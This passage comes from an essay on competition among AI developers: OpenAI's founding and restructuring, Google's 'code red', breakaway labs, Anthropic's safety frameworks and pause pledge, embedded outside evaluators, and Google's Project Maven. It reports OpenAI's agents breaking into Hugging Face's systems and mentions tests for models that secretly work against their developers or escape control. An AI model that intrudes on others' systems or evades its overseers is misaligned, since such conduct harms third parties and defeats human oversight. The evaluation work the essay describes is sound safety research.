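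Altman suggested to Musk a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. It would recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers and pay them like start-up employees, while a nonprofit held the technology for the world. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. In another email, which Tech Emails lists among the court exhibits, Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals. The plan was therefore to build general AI first, which a watchdog or safety institute would not have done.

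OpenAI opened in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion. Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, called it a "research project" and said he didn't share its founders' fear of intelligent machines. DeepMind seems to have taken OpenAI more seriously. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Altman said he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI "to try to kill it". This was a rumour about a competitor, but if it was true, OpenAI had started a bidding war for researchers before it had built anything.

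Altman's email made an early version of the argument "if we do not build it, someone else will". He addressed whether others would build AGI, but not how they would react to a new competitor.

The founders also feared what DeepMind might do with AGI. Musk wrote in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Tom's Hardware also attributes to him the worry that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, "could create an AGI dictatorship". In the exhibit listed by Tech Emails, those words follow "You are concerned that" in a message to Musk from Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder. Sutskever wrote it in 2017, two years after the founding, when Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit company. He argued that OpenAI shouldn't create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator either.

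### The cost of keeping up

OpenAI published a Charter in April 2018 that set out how it would pursue its mission. The Charter states that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI was a charity, but its budget now had to keep up with the spending of Google, one of the richest companies in the world.

OpenAI said in 2024 that its nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, a small part of the $1 billion pledged. At one point Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years. The emails that Transformer describes show the founders also looking for money elsewhere. Altman considered launching a cryptocurrency, which Musk thought would ruin OpenAI's credibility. Microsoft proposed a partnership in 2016, and Musk wrote that the terms made him "feel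 nauseous".

Musk insisted that OpenAI raise "billions" to be relevant beside Google, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). He also tried to make it part of his car company, Tesla, and he left the board in 2018. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers later presented evidence that Musk had agreed in 2018 that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit arm to attract large investors.

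OpenAI created that arm in 2019 and capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI said at the time that computing power was expensive and that the most obvious way to pay for it was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Instead, it planned to license its technology to Microsoft. Within a year it was also selling access to its GPT-3 model directly, and in 2022 it released ChatGPT.

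By 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. Investors with that much at stake want the company to keep up with its competitors, and so do employees who own a share of it. Their influence became clear in November 2023, after the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman for lack of candour. Microsoft and the staff pressed for his return, he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

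Investors in a $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 set the condition that their money would turn into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company. It did so in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control and about a quarter of the shares, but the conversion removed the cap on profits. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had presented that cap as a safeguard, because investors with unlimited upside might push the company to deploy something catastrophically dangerous.

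OpenAI's lawyers told the court in 2026 that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Rivalry with Google had been the reason for founding OpenAI as a nonprofit, and OpenAI now gave it as the reason for putting a business in charge of most of its work. The verdict that May didn't settle whether this broke a promise, because the advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal.

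### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within five days. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* notes that Altman has since called that version a "bumbling preview".

Google already had the underlying science. Its researchers had published the transformer, the neural network design that the "T" in ChatGPT stands for, in 2017. Google announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT, but had not opened it to the general public. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of the engineers behind that work, left the same year because Google wouldn't release their chatbot. Google earned most of its money from advertising beside search results, and a chatbot that made things up could damage a product people trusted. In December 2022, executives told staff that Google had more reputation to lose than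 a start-up did.

In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January the newspaper described Google's plans for more than 20 new AI products, faster internal reviews of whether products were fair and ethical, and a "recalibrated" level of acceptable risk. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft added an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said of Google in an interview with The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Bard got a fact about the James Webb telescope wrong in an advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public in March, 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release. In April it merged its two main AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, and the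 combined team produced Gemini by the end of the year.

This is unusually good evidence about *R*, the follower's reaction, because little else had changed. Google had roughly the same technology in October 2022 as in February 2023, but it went from holding a chatbot back to rushing one out. It also loosened its safety reviews. Microsoft was partly responsible, since a start-up with no search engine behind it would have threatened Google's main business less. But Microsoft was involved because OpenAI had needed computing power.

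### The companies that broke away

OpenAI's founders reasoned that somebody they didn't trust was about to build AGI, so they should build it first. Several people then thought the same about OpenAI and concluded that they should build AGI before it did.

Dario Amodei, who had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and founded Anthropic in 2021. He has said that his group believed models would keep improving with more computing power, and that scale needed to be accompanied by work on safety. In his account, OpenAI's leadership was convinced of the first point but not sufficiently of the second. He has also said that arguing inside an organisation for a different vision is less productive than leaving to pursue it.

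Musk followed, incorporating xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He complained that OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct and had become a profit-seeking company under Microsoft's influence. He wanted a third choice besides OpenAI and Google, and argued that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe.

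Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman in 2023 and then regretted it, left in May 2024. A month later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which says its only product will be a safe superintelligence and that its business model protects it from short-term commercial pressure. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2015. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Her case fits the pattern less well because she didn't present OpenAI as a danger. She said she wanted AI systems that people could understand and customise more easily, and that knowledge of how to train them was too concentrated in a few laboratories.

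Companies founded by a breakaway team start quickly. Anthropic's founders included lead researchers on GPT-3, who already knew that scaling up was worthwhile and how to do it. A competitor that hires a few people from the leading company gains some of this knowledge, but a breakaway starts with a whole team that has already worked together.

OpenAI tried to slow these companies down by limiting their funding. It asked investors in the $6.6 billion round to stop backing Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and the AI search company Perplexity, according to two people who spoke to The Information. The request wasn't contractually binding, and one investor who had put in a large sum said it wouldn't stop them from funding a competitor. It didn't stop Anthropic from attracting investors, who by April 2026 valued the company at about $800 billion, close to OpenAI's own valuation. OpenAI was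 by then assuring its backers that it had more computing power than Anthropic, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports.

### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was worried about a race late in AGI development that left no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

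This promise makes sense in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because the leader can take more care once the runner-up drops out. Keeping it could have had a substantial effect in 2026. On Epoch's scores from the first half of that year, Anthropic was nearly level with OpenAI but almost six points ahead of Google, which would have become Anthropic's nearest rival if OpenAI had stood aside.

A weakness of the promise is that the Charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether another project shares its values, whether it is careful enough, and how likely it is to succeed within two years. The two-year odds are only an example of what the trigger "might be". The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but people can disagree for years about whether a system meets that description. The Charter has no independent panel like the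 one in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights were for years due to end when OpenAI achieved AGI, and in October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of experts would have to verify any such claim.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. It came closest to joining a competitor in November 2023, when its board, having just dismissed Altman, approached Dario Amodei about merging with Anthropic. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* describes this as part of an attempt to persuade Amodei to become chief executive, and the idea didn't get far. Nothing in her account suggests that the directors thought Anthropic was close to AGI.

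It is unclear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI has not announced that it is withdrawing the Charter, which was still on its website in June 2026 with the clause intact. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* treats the Charter's definition of AGI as current in September 2026. But the new list of principles that Altman (2026) set out in April, in *Our principles*, does not include the promise. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which falls well short of dropping out to help a rival. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, since Altman neither repeated the promise nor revoked it. His silence on it is odd, because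 he did promise to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change.

The clause has probably lapsed in practice. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought AGI had arrived and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". If he is right, OpenAI built AGI itself and the clause never applied. Otherwise, Anthropic is a plausible candidate for OpenAI's help, but OpenAI has kept competing with it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Altman and Brockman argue that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. This view is respectable and was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI, but it gives the company little reason to stop competing.

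The Foundation's directors could still insist that the company help a competitor. But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring a year later, nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board, so they also have duties to the business that would lose by helping.

### What would have happened without OpenAI

Critics of OpenAI's founding say that it turned one leading project into several and started the race sooner. Defenders usually reply that Google already had the key research and that computing was getting cheaper every year, so without OpenAI the same race would have started only a little later.

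The scientific history strongly supports the defence. DeepMind was pursuing AGI five years before OpenAI existed, and a Google team invented the transformer. Many of OpenAI's early researchers would have worked on AI anyway. Sutskever came from Google, and Altman planned to gather the top 50 people in the field, not to train new ones. Some of them might have persuaded Google to scale up its models just as early.

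Language models also needed less computing over time. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing budget could reach the same level about 27 months later, or sooner if chips also got cheaper. The rate may not apply to a world without OpenAI, because OpenAI's own research produced some of the savings.

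One or two years is a reasonable but rough guess at how much OpenAI brought forward the very large language model. OpenAI published GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. DeepMind described Gopher, a model of comparable size, 19 months later, in December 2021, and Google followed with PaLM in April 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. These delays may overstate how far behind DeepMind and Google were, since both could have finished work well before publishing it. The delays may also understate how long the two would have taken alone, because they had learned from GPT-3 that a model of that size was worth building.

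The evidence on release is better. Google kept LaMDA from the public for 18 months while no competitor had a popular chatbot, then took 16 weeks to launch its own chatbot once a competitor did. Another company might soon have pushed Google to release one anyway. Shazeer and De Freitas opened their own chatbot service, Character.AI, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. But Google didn't declare a code red over it, so the existence of a rival chatbot alone evidently wasn't enough to prompt a release.

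OpenAI's effect on the number of competitors is clearer still. Anthropic's founders worked together at OpenAI and left over disagreements there, and Musk started xAI largely in opposition to OpenAI, which he had helped to found. The departure of Shazeer and De Freitas suggests that Google might have had breakaways too, but it is hard to believe that it would have produced these two companies. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra competitors increase the danger.

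Still, the founders got part of what they wanted. Google did not end up with AGI to itself, and by November 2026 its best model ranked behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's on the Artificial Analysis index. That is a success if one company controlling AGI would be worse than a close race. Altman also defends early release, arguing that society has to experience each level of AI capability in turn to learn how to live with it. ChatGPT did make voters and legislators pay attention to AI years before they otherwise might have.

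The largest unknown is how Google would have behaved without a close competitor. It was slow to release LaMDA, but it was protecting its reputation and its search business, and those motives might not have made it careful with a system far more powerful than a chatbot. If Google would have been careful, OpenAI's founders gave up the benefit of a long lead held by a safer company than they supposed. They could not have known this in 2015, and Altman did not raise the question in his email.

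## Anthropic's attempt to lead by example

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI believing they could build AGI more carefully. But a careful company can't protect anyone from its competitors' mistakes, so they also needed a way to change how those competitors behaved. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls their method the "race to the top", meaning competition in which one company's good practice pushes others to match it. He claims this can make AI across the industry less dangerous than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

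Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry. Good practice also attracts talented people, and rivals who want to hire them have to match it. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

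The story about candidates is hard to check because Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the mechanism, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he suggests that candidates may praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits want.

Amodei denies that the race to the top means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, but he admits a tension. The leading company can do the most to raise others' standards, yet its lead also speeds up the whole field. In terms of *R*, the follower's reaction, Anthropic's example may make rivals more careful while its success makes them hurry. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races and drawing others into both. He considers its safety standards far too low to justify the extra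 speed, and notes that by Amodei's own account a company can also set an example from second place.

Whether Anthropic's example has worked depends on what rivals copied. Repeating a promise takes almost no effort. Copying a procedure, such as a test for dangerous capabilities, takes staff and computing power. Copying restraint requires a company to give up something it wants, such as revenue, a launch date or control over what the public learns.

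### The spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It was the first frontier safety framework, a set of rules a developer publishes on the safeguards required at each level of capability. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks, or showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever the safeguards for a model's level were not ready.

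OpenAI followed three months later and Google DeepMind five months after that. Their first versions had much in common with Anthropic's:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| First version | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Thresholds | AI Safety Levels | Low, medium, high and critical risk | Critical Capability Levels |
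| Retest when effective computing power grows | Fourfold | Twofold | Sixfold |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | No release above medium risk, no further development above high | Pause, or take other steps such as more precise tests |

(Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more hardware.)

All three companies test models for specific dangers, set thresholds in advance and tie safeguards to those thresholds. Anthropic's rivals therefore copied its procedure as well as its vocabulary, though not its exact commitments. Google DeepMind left itself freer than Anthropic to continue when safeguards were late.

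Anthropic's example probably led other developers to publish their safety frameworks sooner and shaped the frameworks' design, but some would have appeared without it. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and is now called METR, had been developing the idea of such policies and published its own explanation of them a week after Anthropic published its policy. The British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind released its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul, where governments wanted companies to promise to publish such frameworks.

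At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model whose risk it couldn't keep below that level. Of the nine developers introduced at the start, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Z.ai signed, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not.

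The commitments spread Anthropic's central promise much further than the company's own policy could have. But they had no common thresholds, inspector or penalties, so each signatory decided which risks were intolerable and judged its own compliance.

### What the signatories did

By METR's count, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025. Z.ai was not among them. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that covered only future models, then missed its own May deadline for a final version. It released Grok 4 in July without a safety report and published the finished framework in August.

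Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the document describing its safety tests about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The dispute concerned a delay of a few weeks and the contents of a report, but the signatories to the commitments had given nobody the authority to settle it.

There is better evidence that rivals copied costly safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as high-risk in biology and added similar protections. Both companies use classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests and block the answers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January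 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that classifiers made up close to 5% of the cost of running some Anthropic models. He also warned that not every company used them and that any company could save money by removing them.

OpenAI may have been following its own framework rather than reacting to Anthropic, but that framework was probably influenced by Anthropic's. A 5% cost is a modest sacrifice, much smaller than stopping work on a valuable model. Anthropic had also made its own rules easier to meet. About a week before it released Opus 4, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that level 3 security had to stop.

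### Clauses about rivals

The early frameworks mostly tied safeguards to what a company's own model could do. Later versions also took account of what competitors were doing.

OpenAI added the best-known clause of this kind in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. It must also conclude that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

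Anthropic had written a similar exception six months earlier. Under its October 2024 policy, it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that it would then add little to the existing danger. If it lowered them, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. Google wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In the same month, Meta set its highest threshold at models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that adds nothing to what a rival already offers may fall below it.

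Although Anthropic was trying to lead by example, it was among the first companies to make its rules depend on what its rivals did. There is no evidence that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, and the same competitive pressure could have led both companies to it.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can download a model that will help build a weapon, an attacker can use it instead of a safer model, so the safer model's refusal prevents less harm. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control. Even if a rival's badly trained model might escape its developer's control, a second badly trained model is no less dangerous and adds another chance of disaster.

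The clauses also give the least careful developer influence over the rest. If one company releases a model with weak protections, a second can lower its safeguards until they are only slightly better, and a third can then cite both to justify lowering its own. All three can follow their published rules while standards fall across the industry. OpenAI's condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

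### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy took effect. Until then, it had promised to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards, with narrow exceptions. Under the new version, it expects to delay development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped and that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the strictest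 security measures in the old policy also looked impossible for one company to achieve without government help.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires a public roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic describes the dangers of its models and explains why it considers them acceptable. The company still promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

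Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* that the change showed Anthropic shifting into "triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. He approved of the plans for more openness but worried that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

A promise to pause is also most useful when keeping it would hurt. In an assurance game, such a promise could give rivals the confidence to choose caution, but only if it holds when the race is close. But the old pledge had stood for more than two years without persuading OpenAI or Google to hold back regardless of what others did, so Anthropic had some reason to think its example had reached its limit.

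Under the new rule, how cautious Anthropic must be depends on the size of its lead, much as in the formula of Armstrong and colleagues. Because leads in this field last for weeks, the rule will seldom require Anthropic to wait.

Because Risk Reports replaced a firmer promise, their accuracy matters a lot. Anthropic gave METR private evidence to check them against, and the results were mixed. In its May review of the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the section's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

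A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined the August report. It agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the review also found that the public version of the report "overall understates" how much development was speeding up.

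METR published that review on 5 November together with a larger study. After examining internal data and interviewing staff for about 11 weeks, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had probably crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, though this was not a formal METR finding. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, promised a report on where the company stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

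These findings support both sides of the argument about leading by example. Anthropic risked losing money by letting outsiders contradict it in public in the same month that it planned to sell shares on the stock market. But the study also gives some idea of the downside of Amodei's tension. The company that wants to set the standard for care is also getting faster, and its rivals have to respond to its speed as well as its standards.

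### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which was a new test of the race to the top. These evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is imperfect because regulators have legal powers and a bank can't choose its supervisor.

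Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment, including "employee-like access".

AI companies had already given outsiders considerable access. In 2025, METR used private documents and staff interviews to review a trial Risk Report from Anthropic. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test their most capable internal models, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI. Amodei proposed replacing such visits with a continuing presence.

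Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant power over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. OpenAI had set out its own wishes on 22 September in a list of four areas and seven principles, which included time to fix problems before an assessor published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

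Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access, less than five weeks after its promise. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries the design could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies. The worry has some basis, because attackers stole an access key from METR in 2026, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

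OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. For that reason, Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work than an audit (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

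The terms differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk assessors, with set exclusions | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; with others, Apollo must tell OpenAI first | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
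| Publishing | No veto, narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what staff said unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators before it fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted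 to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessment, that OpenAI expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often also approves the assessors' individual staff. That objection is weaker than the one about access, since a company has to screen anyone who will see its secrets. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the work, and it can reveal which requests for access OpenAI refused.

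Anthropic's other partnerships are also much more limited than its arrangement with METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. CNA reports that evaluators with SecureBio's level of access need Anthropic's approval to publish. Transluce has more freedom to publish at OpenAI than SecureBio has at Anthropic. The two companies differ most in their best arrangements.

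In Fudenberg and Koh's model, competitors find it easier to slow down together if each can quickly see the other's hidden progress. Because Transluce cannot report on unreleased models, it does little to shorten the delay before competitors see that progress. METR's November study of Anthropic did shorten it, because the study drew on internal models and gave the public an estimate of their progress. McCandlish has said that this study was separate from the embedded programme, but it shows what evaluators can produce with access to internal models.

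Competition also limits Anthropic's openness. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give rivals a roadmap and make the danger worse. His argument is reasonable, though it also suits a company with trade secrets to protect. Rivals can therefore learn that Anthropic is moving faster, but they can't see much of the evidence for how dangerous that is.

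Anthropic's pledge almost certainly explains the timing and wording of Altman's, but it explains less of what OpenAI did afterwards. The Hugging Face attack had put OpenAI under pressure to give outsiders access, and OpenAI presented the November programme as part of its commitments under a White House accord. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement left out Altman's promise. He still welcomes the programme, because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it and the assessors are credible.

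OpenAI copied Anthropic's words within hours and part of the procedure within nine weeks. It has not yet copied the more demanding part, letting outsiders talk freely to its staff and publish what they learn about its unreleased models. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

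## Google's and Anthropic's refusals of military work

A developer can also try to influence the race by refusing a customer. Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 after its staff protested, and Anthropic lost its Pentagon business in 2026 because it would not allow two uses of Claude. Other companies took the work both times, and this kind of substitution is the usual reason for thinking such refusals futile. A refusal can still matter if the customer has to wait, gets a worse product or accepts limits it would otherwise have rejected.

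### What armed forces want from AI developers

Armed forces want general models because one system can help with intelligence, planning, cyber operations and weapons. Unless a state runs its own AGI programme, its armed forces have to get these models from the companies that build them. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes including "warfighting", automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence. These prototypes became the basis of AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

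MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a repost of a BBC report, describes some of the intelligence work. Analysts search satellite images and drone footage in the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. Data from Maven went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

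The contracts are small compared with the companies' other income. Anthropic's ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* puts the company's annual revenue, projected from current sales, at $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. The Pentagon therefore accounted for at most 0.7% of that revenue in February and 0.2% in May.

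Military customers matter mainly for the pressure they add. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's Emil Michael on the danger of depending on a model that "hadn't kept up with the frontier". A buyer who always wants the best current model rewards the developer that releases first. A government can also punish a supplier in ways that ordinary customers can't.

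### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming more video than its analysts could watch. People labelled objects in sample frames, and engineers used the labelled frames to train software to find similar objects in new footage. The software sorted these objects into 38 categories and flagged them for an analyst. The Pentagon first used it in the war against Islamic State.

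Google joined as a subcontractor that September, providing machine-learning software and engineering help. When Gizmodo revealed its role in March 2018, Google said the technology flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses only. Many employees didn't accept the distinction, since software that finds people in drone footage can help someone decide whom to strike. More than 4,000 signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology, and about a dozen resigned. Managers had told staff the contract was worth $9 million, but internal emails put it at $15 million, with hopes that it would grow to as much as $250 million.

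On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Google published AI principles in which it pledged not to build weapons or other technology whose "principal purpose" was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. It would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. The phrase "principal purpose" was loose enough that Google could have argued for keeping Maven, whose main purpose was to analyse video.

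That October, Google also stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

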